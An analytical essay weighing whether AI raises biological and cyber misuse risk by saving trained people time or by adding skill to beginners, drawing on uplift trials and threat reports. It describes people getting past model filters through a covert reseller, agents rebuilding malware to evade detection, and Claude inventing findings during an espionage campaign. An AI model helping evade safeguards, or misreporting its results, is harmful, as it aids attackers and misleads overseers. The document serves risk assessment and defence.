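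Klempner's own argument depends partly on persistence. Klempner states as a fact that half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles, which matches Righetti's very uncertain best guess. An attacker refused by a commercial model can switch to an open model, which anyone can download and run. Klempner says the extra trouble of switching is enough to double the effort of an attack, which would put off half the attackers. The extra trouble should put some people off, but to double the effort, switching would have to add another year of work to a year-long project, which is hard to believe.

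A persistent attacker can succeed without expertise. Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no training in chemistry, spent almost three months on a rented farm carrying out the complex chemical syntheses he needed to build a bomb. In July 2011 he killed 77 people, eight of them with the bomb. Brent and McKelvey (2025) use his case in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, to argue that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many assessors think.

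The case may also be evidence about persistence. Breivik had no expert help and no AI model, but he kept going through long, solitary work that most people would have abandoned. On Righetti's curve, about a third of those who put in a month would have lasted as long as he did. If drive was what set him apart, more people could do what he did with a tool that made the work shorter or less discouraging.

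Breivik's case supports the idea that persistence matters, but it weakens the claim that trained people are the main danger. He was a beginner, and that claim assumes that something other than a lack of drive stops beginners. He is also a single case, and he is well known because he succeeded. Equally determined people who failed at the chemistry would be much harder to find. Making an explosive is also a different task from making a virus, so his case doesn't show how far patience would get a beginner in biology.

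### Whether AI helps people finish ordinary projects

Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI makes attackers more persistent, so the best available evidence comes from students and office workers. Some of it supports the hypothesis. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, which suggests that people take on more when the work takes less effort. But these were paid employees with colleagues and deadlines, which gave them reasons to finish that a person working alone on a secret project does not have.

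Students also tend to report feeling more motivated when they use AI. In a survey of Chinese students in the humanities and social sciences, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), 65% said AI had made them more motivated to learn, including 23% who said much more. Another 22% noticed almost no change, and 13% felt less motivated. *Generative AI an academic equalizer* cites reviews and classroom experiments that also found higher motivation with AI-assisted teaching. But students who feel more motivated may still not finish what they start.

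Results are less encouraging when people lose access to the AI. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments in which 3,562 people did workplace tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did the next without it. Their intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in the work for its own sake, fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, according to Fortune (2025).

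Liu and colleagues, whose fraction trials came up earlier, found a similar pattern in reading. In a third trial, people answered five comprehension questions with or without AI, then three more alone. Those who had used AI skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% in the control group. Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to tasks taking seconds, so unaided work starts to feel slower and harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they can do, and so lose confidence sooner.

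How people use AI may also matter. In the second fraction trial, participants who mainly asked the AI for hints later skipped 5% of problems, slightly fewer than the control group, though they may have been more motivated to begin with. If the way they used AI did cause the difference, that would favour trained people, who are better placed to use AI as an assistant and keep doing the thinking themselves.

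These experiments measure what happens when people lose access to AI. An attacker who keeps access would face something similar only at steps AI can't do, such as bench work in a laboratory.

AI can also lead people to choose short projects over long ones. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows how in an economic model of a junior researcher who chooses between a short project that pays 1 immediately if it succeeds and a long one that pays more, but only in the next period. That later reward is worth G today. An unskilled researcher succeeds with probability p when working alone and with a higher probability q when AI does the work.

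Choosing the long project takes self-control because the researcher has to pass up a quick reward. In the model, this effort reduces the long project's value by α times the square of that reward, where α is larger for people who find temptation harder to resist. Without AI, the short project is worth p and the long one is worth pG − αp², so the researcher chooses the long project if α is below (G − 1)/p. If AI does the work, the limit falls to (G − 1)/q because q is larger than p.

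Suppose p is 0.4, q is 0.8 and G is 1.5. AI then lowers the limit from 1.25 to about 0.63, so a researcher whose α is 0.8 would choose the long project without AI and the short one with it. With AI, the quick reward is twice as likely, which makes it harder to turn down. AI can push people towards short projects even when they don't use it, because they still have to resist the option of using it.

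For someone whose motivation comes and goes, this would mean that AI makes many other things more appealing than the half-finished project. Fudenberg and Levine also find that AI can have the opposite effect and lead some researchers to build skills they would otherwise have neglected. But in their model, AI only raises the chance that a project succeeds, and the reward for the long project always arrives one period later. If AI brought that reward forward, as the hypothesis assumes, the person would have less temptation to overcome.

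## What trials find for beginners and for trained people

The hypothesis's third and fourth premises are that AI makes trained people's work substantially shorter or easier, and that something AI can't supply still stops beginners. Researchers have tested parts of both in uplift trials, but the trials are hard to compare because they measured different things. Some graded the correctness of answers or written plans, others counted how many people completed a practical task, and a few recorded how long it took. The hypothesis is about completion and speed, but almost all the trial data on trained people concern correctness.

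### Beginners in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area for Active Site, a research organisation. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, and used harmless materials for five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use search engines, textbooks and videos. A randomly chosen half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

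The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so the trial found no evidence that AI helped people complete all three.

So few people finished, though, that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completion. They later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have made success somewhat less likely, and it probably didn't make success more than about 2.6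 times as likely.

People with AI did make more progress within the tasks. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also needed fewer attempts at this task and succeeded about six days sooner on average.

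The six-day figure depends on how many people succeeded as well as how fast they were, because the average counts people who never succeeded as if they had taken the whole study period. A group with more successes therefore has a shorter average time even if its successful members were no quicker. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in speed on the other tasks.

The beginners with AI started more tasks and got through more steps than those without it, but about as many failed to finish. This may mean that AI saved them time without giving them the skill to finish, which would fit the hypothesis. But the trial stopped after eight weeks, so it doesn't show how many of those who got further would have finished with a few more weeks and how many would have remained stuck.

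Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout, so there was little sign that AI made the work feel easier. Thirteen people in the AI group and 12 in the other group left early or missed too many sessions. These counts are the trial's closest measure of persistence, but they are weak evidence of how long people would keep going on their own, because Active Site paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol.

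A much smaller study found hints of the same pattern. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a three-day task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The task was to put a gene into bacteria and get them to make a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After those who failed tried again, the totals were four and three. Chemical tests confirmed the protein for three people in the AI group and two in the other.

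The AI group's clear lead on the first attempt shrank once the others had tried again, as one would expect if AI mainly saves time. But with five people in each group, one person's bad day could have produced the same numbers. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the completion rates don't measure how well people would have done alone. Some participants said the model's long answers slowed them down.

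### Bad advice or unskilled hands

People soon offered two explanations for the Active Site result. Some thought the beginners had lacked tacit knowledge, which no chatbot could give them. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. The first explanation supports the fourth premise of the hypothesis, while the second suggests the premise will fail as models improve.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, focuses on the DNA assembly task, the only one of the five that the AI group completed less often than the internet group. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. They could do this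 at a computer, so AI should have been especially useful.

Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 12 completed the task. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 whose plan could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original analysis suggested that most people failed in the lab work, because it counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, but many of those 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones.

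Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit on the success rate for the hands-on part. The 29 people who started with a workable plan may have been more careful than the rest, who might have failed at the bench even with a good plan. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, so good advice might at most have doubled the number of successes. The figures cover only the AI group, and people relying on the internet may have made similar mistakes.

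The analysis also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants. The older models also handled badly written prompts less well, which matters because beginners often don't know what to ask. Hong and colleagues had noticed that people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

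This makes the trial weaker evidence that AI saves time but can't supply skill. In the DNA assembly task, much of what stopped beginners was wrong information, which a better model can correct. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed or ran out of time, so correct advice wasn't enough for most of them. Nobody has repeated the trial with 2026 models to see whether more beginners finish.

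### Beginners at a computer

AI has helped beginners much more with work they can do entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program, and each worked either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems.

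People with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On four sets of questions, Zhang and colleagues could also compare beginners with experts who had the internet but no AI. Beginners with AI did better on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and might have closed some of the gap with more time.

Better models can't explain why the gain was so much larger, because the models came from the same generation as those in the Active Site trial. One reason may be that Zhang and colleagues gave participants a clear question, whereas people in the laboratory had to work out what to ask. A beginner can paste a well-written question into a chatbot and copy the answer without understanding either. The models often scored higher alone than when beginners used them, so the result mostly reflects the models' own ability.

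This kind of evidence is also becoming less informative. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests used to assess biological risk. Any beginner with access to a model that answers nearly every question correctly can get a similar score by using its answers.

Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have also found large gains. AI made beginners almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, an account of the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This again measured correctness, though it is closer to practice than a quiz because the institute used a real laboratory in its testing. Transformer also reports that the institute's internal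 studies found that beginners with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That counts against the fourth premise, but some of those beginners might have succeeded without AI. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow the cells.

Hacking studies come closer to testing whether people finish, because everything happens on a computer and an attempt either works or doesn't. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested 38 beginners on eight tasks of the kind a low-skilled attacker might attempt. Across 101 attempts, people who had code written by mid-2025 models completed 0.88 more steps on average than people with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). The group with model-written code got further in seven of the eight tasks.

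This measures progress, and getting a step further doesn't necessarily mean finishing. A second analysis estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with AI-written code would get further than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the benefit could be zero.

The weaker participants seemed to gain most. Among people who had worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. If this holds up, it counts against the idea that AI mainly helps people who are already capable, at least in hacking. Some of the gain may be chance, since people who do badly on one task tend to do better on the next. The comparison included only beginners, so it doesn't show how much a professional would have gained.

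### Trained people writing plans

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with trained people. In the available trials, they wrote answers or plans, usually within a fixed time. In an early one, which OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had studied some biology answered questions about creating biological threats, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the PhDs with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than those without it. The students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher for accuracy and 0.41 points higher for completeness. None of these differences was statistically significant.

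GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the size of the gains matters little now. The study is still useful because it compared trained and less trained people on the same tasks with the same model, which most later trials don't do. The trained people gained more, as the hypothesis predicts, though the difference could be due to chance.

Anthropic has run larger tests of this kind for its system cards, the reports it publishes on a new model's abilities and risks. It gave biologists with PhDs, none of them experts in weapons or biodefence, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 critical failures, each enough to make the procedure fail.

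In the first trial, in 2025, ten people with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as 11 people with only the internet. In the next trial, run for the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, 12 people with that model earned an average of 64% of the points, compared with 37% for six people with only the internet. Another ten people used Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task five times on its own.

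| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| PhD biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| PhD biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| PhD biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

Even the best protocol contained two critical failures, so none of them would have worked as written. The group with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than the group with the older Opus 4.5. This may be because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, but with groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

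The trial scored correctness, but the scores might also reflect speed. Someone who needs 40 hours to write a good protocol will do badly in 16, and so will someone who could never write one. If AI raises both people's scores, it has saved time for the first person and added skill for the second. No group had more than 16 hours, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from saved time and how much from added skill.

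The results from the model working alone are some evidence against the hypothesis. With some extra software tools, Mythos Preview made about as many critical errors by itself as it did with a PhD biologist. If a biologist's training adds so little to the written protocol, a beginner might get almost as good a protocol by giving the model the same task. Any advantage trained people have would then come mainly from doing the laboratory work or recognising errors in the protocol.

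Another Anthropic exercise suggests that expertise still matters. Ten PhD biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had important gaps. Specialists in fields such as virology and biosecurity used the same model, and most produced plans they considered largely workable. But the specialists judged their own plans, while outside experts graded the biologists' plans, so more generous grading may explain some of the difference.

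### How much time AI saves trained people

The evidence on speed is mainly expert opinion. More than a dozen specialists tested Mythos Preview for its system card and rated from 0 to 4 how much it would help someone trying to cause mass harm. The median rating was 2, and nobody gave it a 4. Two biology experts gave it a 3, which meant it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist. The specialists consistently said that it could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session.

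Anthropic describes the median rating as a sign that the model "saves meaningful time", but the rating scale combines time and skill. A 2 means the model saves an expert time and also "fills gaps in adjacent domains", so the rating is not direct support for the third premise. Some specialists thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One pointed out that this might be an illusion, because people find it harder to spot mistakes outside their own field.

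Later models have not received higher ratings from biologists. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 later in 2026, biology experts again gave a median rating of 2, and those who had tried the earlier Mythos 5 rated the new model as equal or worse. The three chemistry experts disagreed more. Two compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0.

The only figures for time saved come from an exercise on protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. For the June 2026 Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic paired each of six PhD-level biologists with someone skilled at using AI models. In 16 hours, each pair wrote a strategy and the protocols for carrying it out. Expert graders estimated that without AI this would have taken 40 to 95 working days, with an average of 72.5.

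If that estimate is right, AI made the planning about 36 times as fast. If the graders had one person in mind rather than a pair, AI cut the person-hours about 18-fold. Both figures are well above the tenfold speed-up that would worry Mowshowitz. But the graders were guessing how long the work would have taken, and nobody did it without AI for comparison. The pairs also wrote plans and didn't carry them out.

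The gain over the whole project would be much smaller, as in the earlier laboratory example. If those 72.5 working days were the planning stage of a 12-month project, cutting them to two days would still leave about eight and a half months of work. On Righetti's persistence curve, about 12% of people would then finish instead of 8%.

The rice exercise also provided evidence about skill. Three of the six biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three pairs with a generalist beat all three pairs with a specialist on both scientific quality and feasibility. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart.

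Seven of the nine participants in the repeat said the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests that the model added to their skill, while the graders' estimate of 72.5 days suggests that it saved them time. Both could be true if the graders were imagining specialists, or if the participants meant they couldn't have finished in the time available.

The exercise also makes it harder to separate trained people from beginners. A general microbiologist is trained in laboratory work but is closer to a beginner in plant disease. If AI can supply the specialist knowledge, more people will have enough training to attempt a given project, and for more of them the remaining obstacle will be time and effort. In that case, AI would act first as a skill multiplier and then as a time multiplier for the same person.

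Trained people also seem to get more reliable help from the same model. Anthropic found that the quality of Mythos 5's chemistry work rose with the user's expertise, although people without expertise still did significantly better with the model than with the internet alone. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. These errors included scaling mistakes of tenfold or more and doses that turned out to be guesses. Following such advice wastes time, so the model may speed up a beginner much less than a trained person.

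Anthropic says that its own protein design experts used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design by about ten times, though the company is describing its own product. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps less in the laboratory. The third premise therefore looks sound for reading, planning and other computer work, but much weaker for projects that depend on experiments.

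Saving time may no longer be AI's main benefit to experts, even for work done on a computer. Anthropic says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find elsewhere. On those tasks, AI adds to the skill of even highly trained people.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In the influential book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that weapons programmes depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people build up through experience and pass on by working together. This would explain why programmes with money, materials and written instructions have still struggled.

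In October 2026, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on this barrier. They say that “tacit knowledge” covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that people can learn manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid, within days if supervised and within weeks if not. Learning to follow a whole protocol or recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

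They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Those skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and around 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a genetic engineering competition. Amateurs, including teenagers, have edited the genes of bacteria at home.

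Most of those people learned with teachers, classmates or a supervisor nearby, which a lone attacker wouldn't have. The laboratory trials are better evidence because their participants had no teaching in the techniques. In a 2024 trial with eight people, Anthropic saw no benefit from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well at basic laboratory tasks, including the people with only the internet. In the Active Site trial, 55% of the internet group grew cells successfully. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be harder because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

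These results support SecureBio's view of individual skills, but are less convincing for a whole project. Only about 6% of the Active Site participants completed the three core tasks, which is close to the 0–5% chance of success that the experts Righetti cites gave a novice. The participants worked in a laboratory that someone else had equipped, with some steps simplified, and never had to combine the tasks into one continuous process.

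Other researchers still think hands-on skill matters more than information. Romero-Severson and colleagues say it is often the main barrier for an untrained person. Hong and colleagues note that both of their groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does. Anthropic says the kind of procedure in its protocol trial is difficult even for experts to carry out.

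If Jia and colleagues are right that basic skills take weeks or months to learn, a lack of persistence is also the main thing stopping many beginners. Like Breivik's case, that would support the idea that persistence matters but weaken the claim that trained people are the main source of added risk.

If the real barrier is expert judgement, trained people keep their advantage for as long as AI can't supply it. Current models still struggle with one kind of judgement, choosing the next step in a research project. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics laboratories, using the records available at the time. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria were based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose points for making a different but reasonable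 choice.

The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. Reilly and colleagues, who work for the company Gamow Labs, concluded from tests with one-sentence hints that the models already had the knowledge they needed. A trained person can often supply such a hint, but a beginner may not know that anything is missing. If that hint is the trained person's only advantage, a modest improvement in the models could remove it.

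## Who has misused AI so far and what it gave them

The people in uplift trials don't want to hurt anyone, so trials can't show who uses AI to cause harm. The fullest public record is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which defines uplift by speed, scale and depth. It describes operations that Anthropic shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the people involved already had relevant skills, and AI mainly did work that they would otherwise have had to do themselves or hire someone to do.

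The table sorts the clearest cases from that report, plus one case from 2025. The sorting is rough because Anthropic rarely knows what people could do before they used its models.

| Who | What they already had | What AI mainly added | Why they did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus and toxin researchers | Training and an institution | Time | Research jobs and grants |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen, Russia and China | Expertise and hardware | Time, and perhaps programming skill | Weapons programmes and contracts |
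| Russian espionage group | Skill and state backing | Time | State service |
| Data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters gang | Criminal experience | Time and some skill | Money |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Unclear | Time and perhaps skill | Politics |
| China-based recruiter of informants in Syria | Knowledge of the targets, but no Arabic | Skill | Probably a state contract |
| Ransomware seller (2025) | Apparently little programming ability | Skill | Money |

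### Scientists who already had laboratories

Anthropic's five biological cases all involve working scientists, not beginners, in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. Most of the scientists had ties to a state. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. The cases show that trained people want AI's help with risky research, but they aren't evidence that anyone wanted a weapon.

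AI's help ranged from clerical work to work close to what a colleague would contribute. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters had limited the researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that Claude mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design.

In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. The application proposed research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, with the stated aim of weakening a virus by removing a gene. A virologist could have written it without AI, so Claude seems to have saved a lot of time, but it also supplied the central hypothesis and the experimental design, which normally come from the expert. The application is a small part of a research project, since most of the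 work happens in the laboratory.

The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mainly with medical aims. One of them told Claude to keep the toxins' identity vague in progress reports for a national programme. Anthropic's filters let most of this work through because the company designed them to keep beginners away from known weapons.

The remaining case shows that a refusal may do little to stop an organised group. In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a reseller that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the reseller was back within days and the research continued.

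This evidence does not support Klempner's claim that the trouble of switching models would put off half of all attackers. However, a business did the switching for these scientists, and a lone attacker would not have that help.

Anthropic compares such research to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. In a programme like that, the scientists don't need to intend harm, and their salaries keep them working when they lose interest. AI could speed up their work, but the state already provides the persistence that, according to the hypothesis, trained individuals lack.

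### Weapons engineers who needed programmers

Anthropic also describes six cases involving conventional weapons, four of which were about developing weapons. In those four, the users wanted software for hardware "with which they already had expertise". A group in northern Yemen, for example, used several copies of Claude to work on a guided rocket. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic says Claude took the place of human software engineers.

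Whether AI added skill or saved time in this case depends on whether we consider one person or the whole group. A rocket engineer who can't write guidance software gained an ability that more hours would not have provided, while a group that could have recruited a programmer saved the time and money of recruiting one. Threat reports mostly describe groups, which makes AI look more like a way to save time than it might for someone working alone.

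The Yemeni group also test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Within hours its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Klempner expects this kind of help to stop people giving up after a failure, but a group running three missile programmes would probably have carried on anyway.

In other cases, AI sped up paperwork and revision. A user whom Anthropic links to a Chinese defence manufacturer had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. Claude also reviewed each draft as a hostile expert would, so the user didn't have to wait for a human reviewer. A Chinese military researcher used AI to take a set of programs for planning attacks on air defences through 12 versions.

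A small team of Russian freelancers more closely resembles the people in the hypothesis. They began writing software for a swarm of attack drones in mid-May 2026 and soon loaded some of it onto circuit boards. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance work. AI may have made such a large project practical for people with other jobs. But the team claimed to have funding from the Russian state, which would be reason enough to continue.

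In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic tested how much of this work its models could do alone by having them write software to fly a simulated drone into a vehicle. The best model, Claude Opus 5, hit the vehicle in 20% of 540 launches across nine levels of difficulty, and no model consistently solved the hardest levels.

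In a separate test of intelligence work, Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to analyse a set of social media posts that a person would need two and a half hours just to read. Anthropic concludes that models can now do some work that once required scarce experts, although access to materials and manufacturing equipment still limits who can build weapons. People who already have the equipment therefore gain most, as the hypothesis would predict. But trained people keep their advantage here because of their equipment, which has little to do with their training.

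### Hackers who did the work of a team

Anthropic's boldest claim is that, in hacking, AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced, state-sponsored operations and individuals. That would mean one skilled person can now do the work of many. The passage's heading, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", makes a different claim, that the person no longer needs the skill.

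The evidence for the first claim is strong. A thief linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used AI agents for nearly all the work of taking login credentials from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. In another break-in, thieves started with one stolen credential and gained full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

AI can also take over work that would otherwise wear people down. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the state-backed hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware. If one did, the agents rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The people involved mainly adjusted the agents' instructions, so the job required less patience from them.

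A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, at least two of them undergraduates, set up their agents to save target lists and instructions between sessions. This let them resume a campaign with all its context, and some of the research continued while they were away. They ran several lines of work in parallel, and one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so nothing suggests that their motivation had lapsed. The same system would also help someone whose motivation comes and goes, because returning to a neglected project would take much less effort.

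The second claim has weaker support. Anthropic's three main examples are the Russian espionage group, the data thieves and a lone hacktivist. The first was a professional operation, and Anthropic calls the thieves "advanced threat actors". Only the hacktivist might have lacked skill. The hacktivist, who spoke French, tracked 42 political parties, media organisations and other targets in Europe, broke into at least 14 of them, and built a search engine for looking up supporters of a political movement by name.

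Anthropic presents the hacktivist as evidence that AI can turn low-level activists into serious threats, but it doesn't establish what this person could do before using Claude. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. They may have been unable to do this alone, or they may have been a good programmer who wanted to work faster.

Anthropic's statement is therefore right about labour, at least for the operations it describes, but it doesn't show that skill no longer matters. It also rests on Anthropic's judgement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, and nobody measured how the same people performed without AI.

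An earlier espionage campaign shows more clearly how AI saved attackers work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes a group that chose its targets and had Claude carry out most of the operation. Anthropic says with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them.

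AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work for GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to TechNadu's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage*. The group relied mainly on existing open-source tools. Claude sometimes invented findings, so people had to check its results. Skilled operators could presumably do this quickly, while a beginner might have wasted days acting on a false report of a break-in. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the skilled operators' advantage has probably shrunk.

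### Cases where AI supplied the skill

The best-known case of AI helping a beginner comes from August 2025, when Anthropic reported on a seller of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The seller apparently could not have written it without AI. If that is right, AI made up for the skill the seller lacked, and everyone who bought the ransomware benefited too.

A person who asks AI to write every part of a program and fix every fault may be unable to do it themselves, or may not want to spend the time. Many professional programmers now work the same way. A chat log can show that someone relied on AI for a task, but it's harder to tell from the log what they could have done without it.

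A case from Syria is easier to classify. A China-based operative who spoke no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants there over several days. Anthropic says that Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived and acted as an expert checking whether the deception was convincing. However patient, the operative could not have held those conversations in Arabic without first learning the language. Claude refused some of the most serious requests, including help with covert interrogation.

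Some experienced criminals gained skill too. The data thieves knew how to steal and sell data in general, but they often didn't understand the systems they had broken into or how each company had arranged its data, and they left those details to AI. AI filled the same kind of gap when it helped general microbiologists plan work on plant disease.

These cases show that AI does more than save time for people who are already capable. They don't show whether it raises risk more by teaching beginners or by helping capable people finish, because Anthropic chose which examples to report and doesn't say how many of the users it banned were already skilled when they started.

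### Faster attacks on old weaknesses

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which sees attacks from the victims' side, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted hacking since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked. But the attacks had become faster, cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale.

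NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. This is more consistent with AI saving attackers time than with AI making them more skilled. The agency's annual review also separates AI's effect on attackers' methods from its effect on their intent.

The finding supports only limited conclusions, because the agency uses "persistence" to mean that attacks keep coming, which software can do unattended. The agency did not measure whether people stay with their projects for longer.

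An attack on an old weakness could also come from a beginner, who would probably start with familiar flaws because the tools and instructions for them already exist. Martin reports that the agency attributes the rise largely to widely available attack software originally made for security testing, cheap open models and illegal resellers. Beginners can use all of these. The rise could come from existing criminals attacking more often or from many new people joining them, and the agency's finding doesn't distinguish between the two.

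### When the user has almost nothing to add

AI saves a person the most time when it does all the work. It came close to this in hacking in December 2026, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never managed to take over the network.

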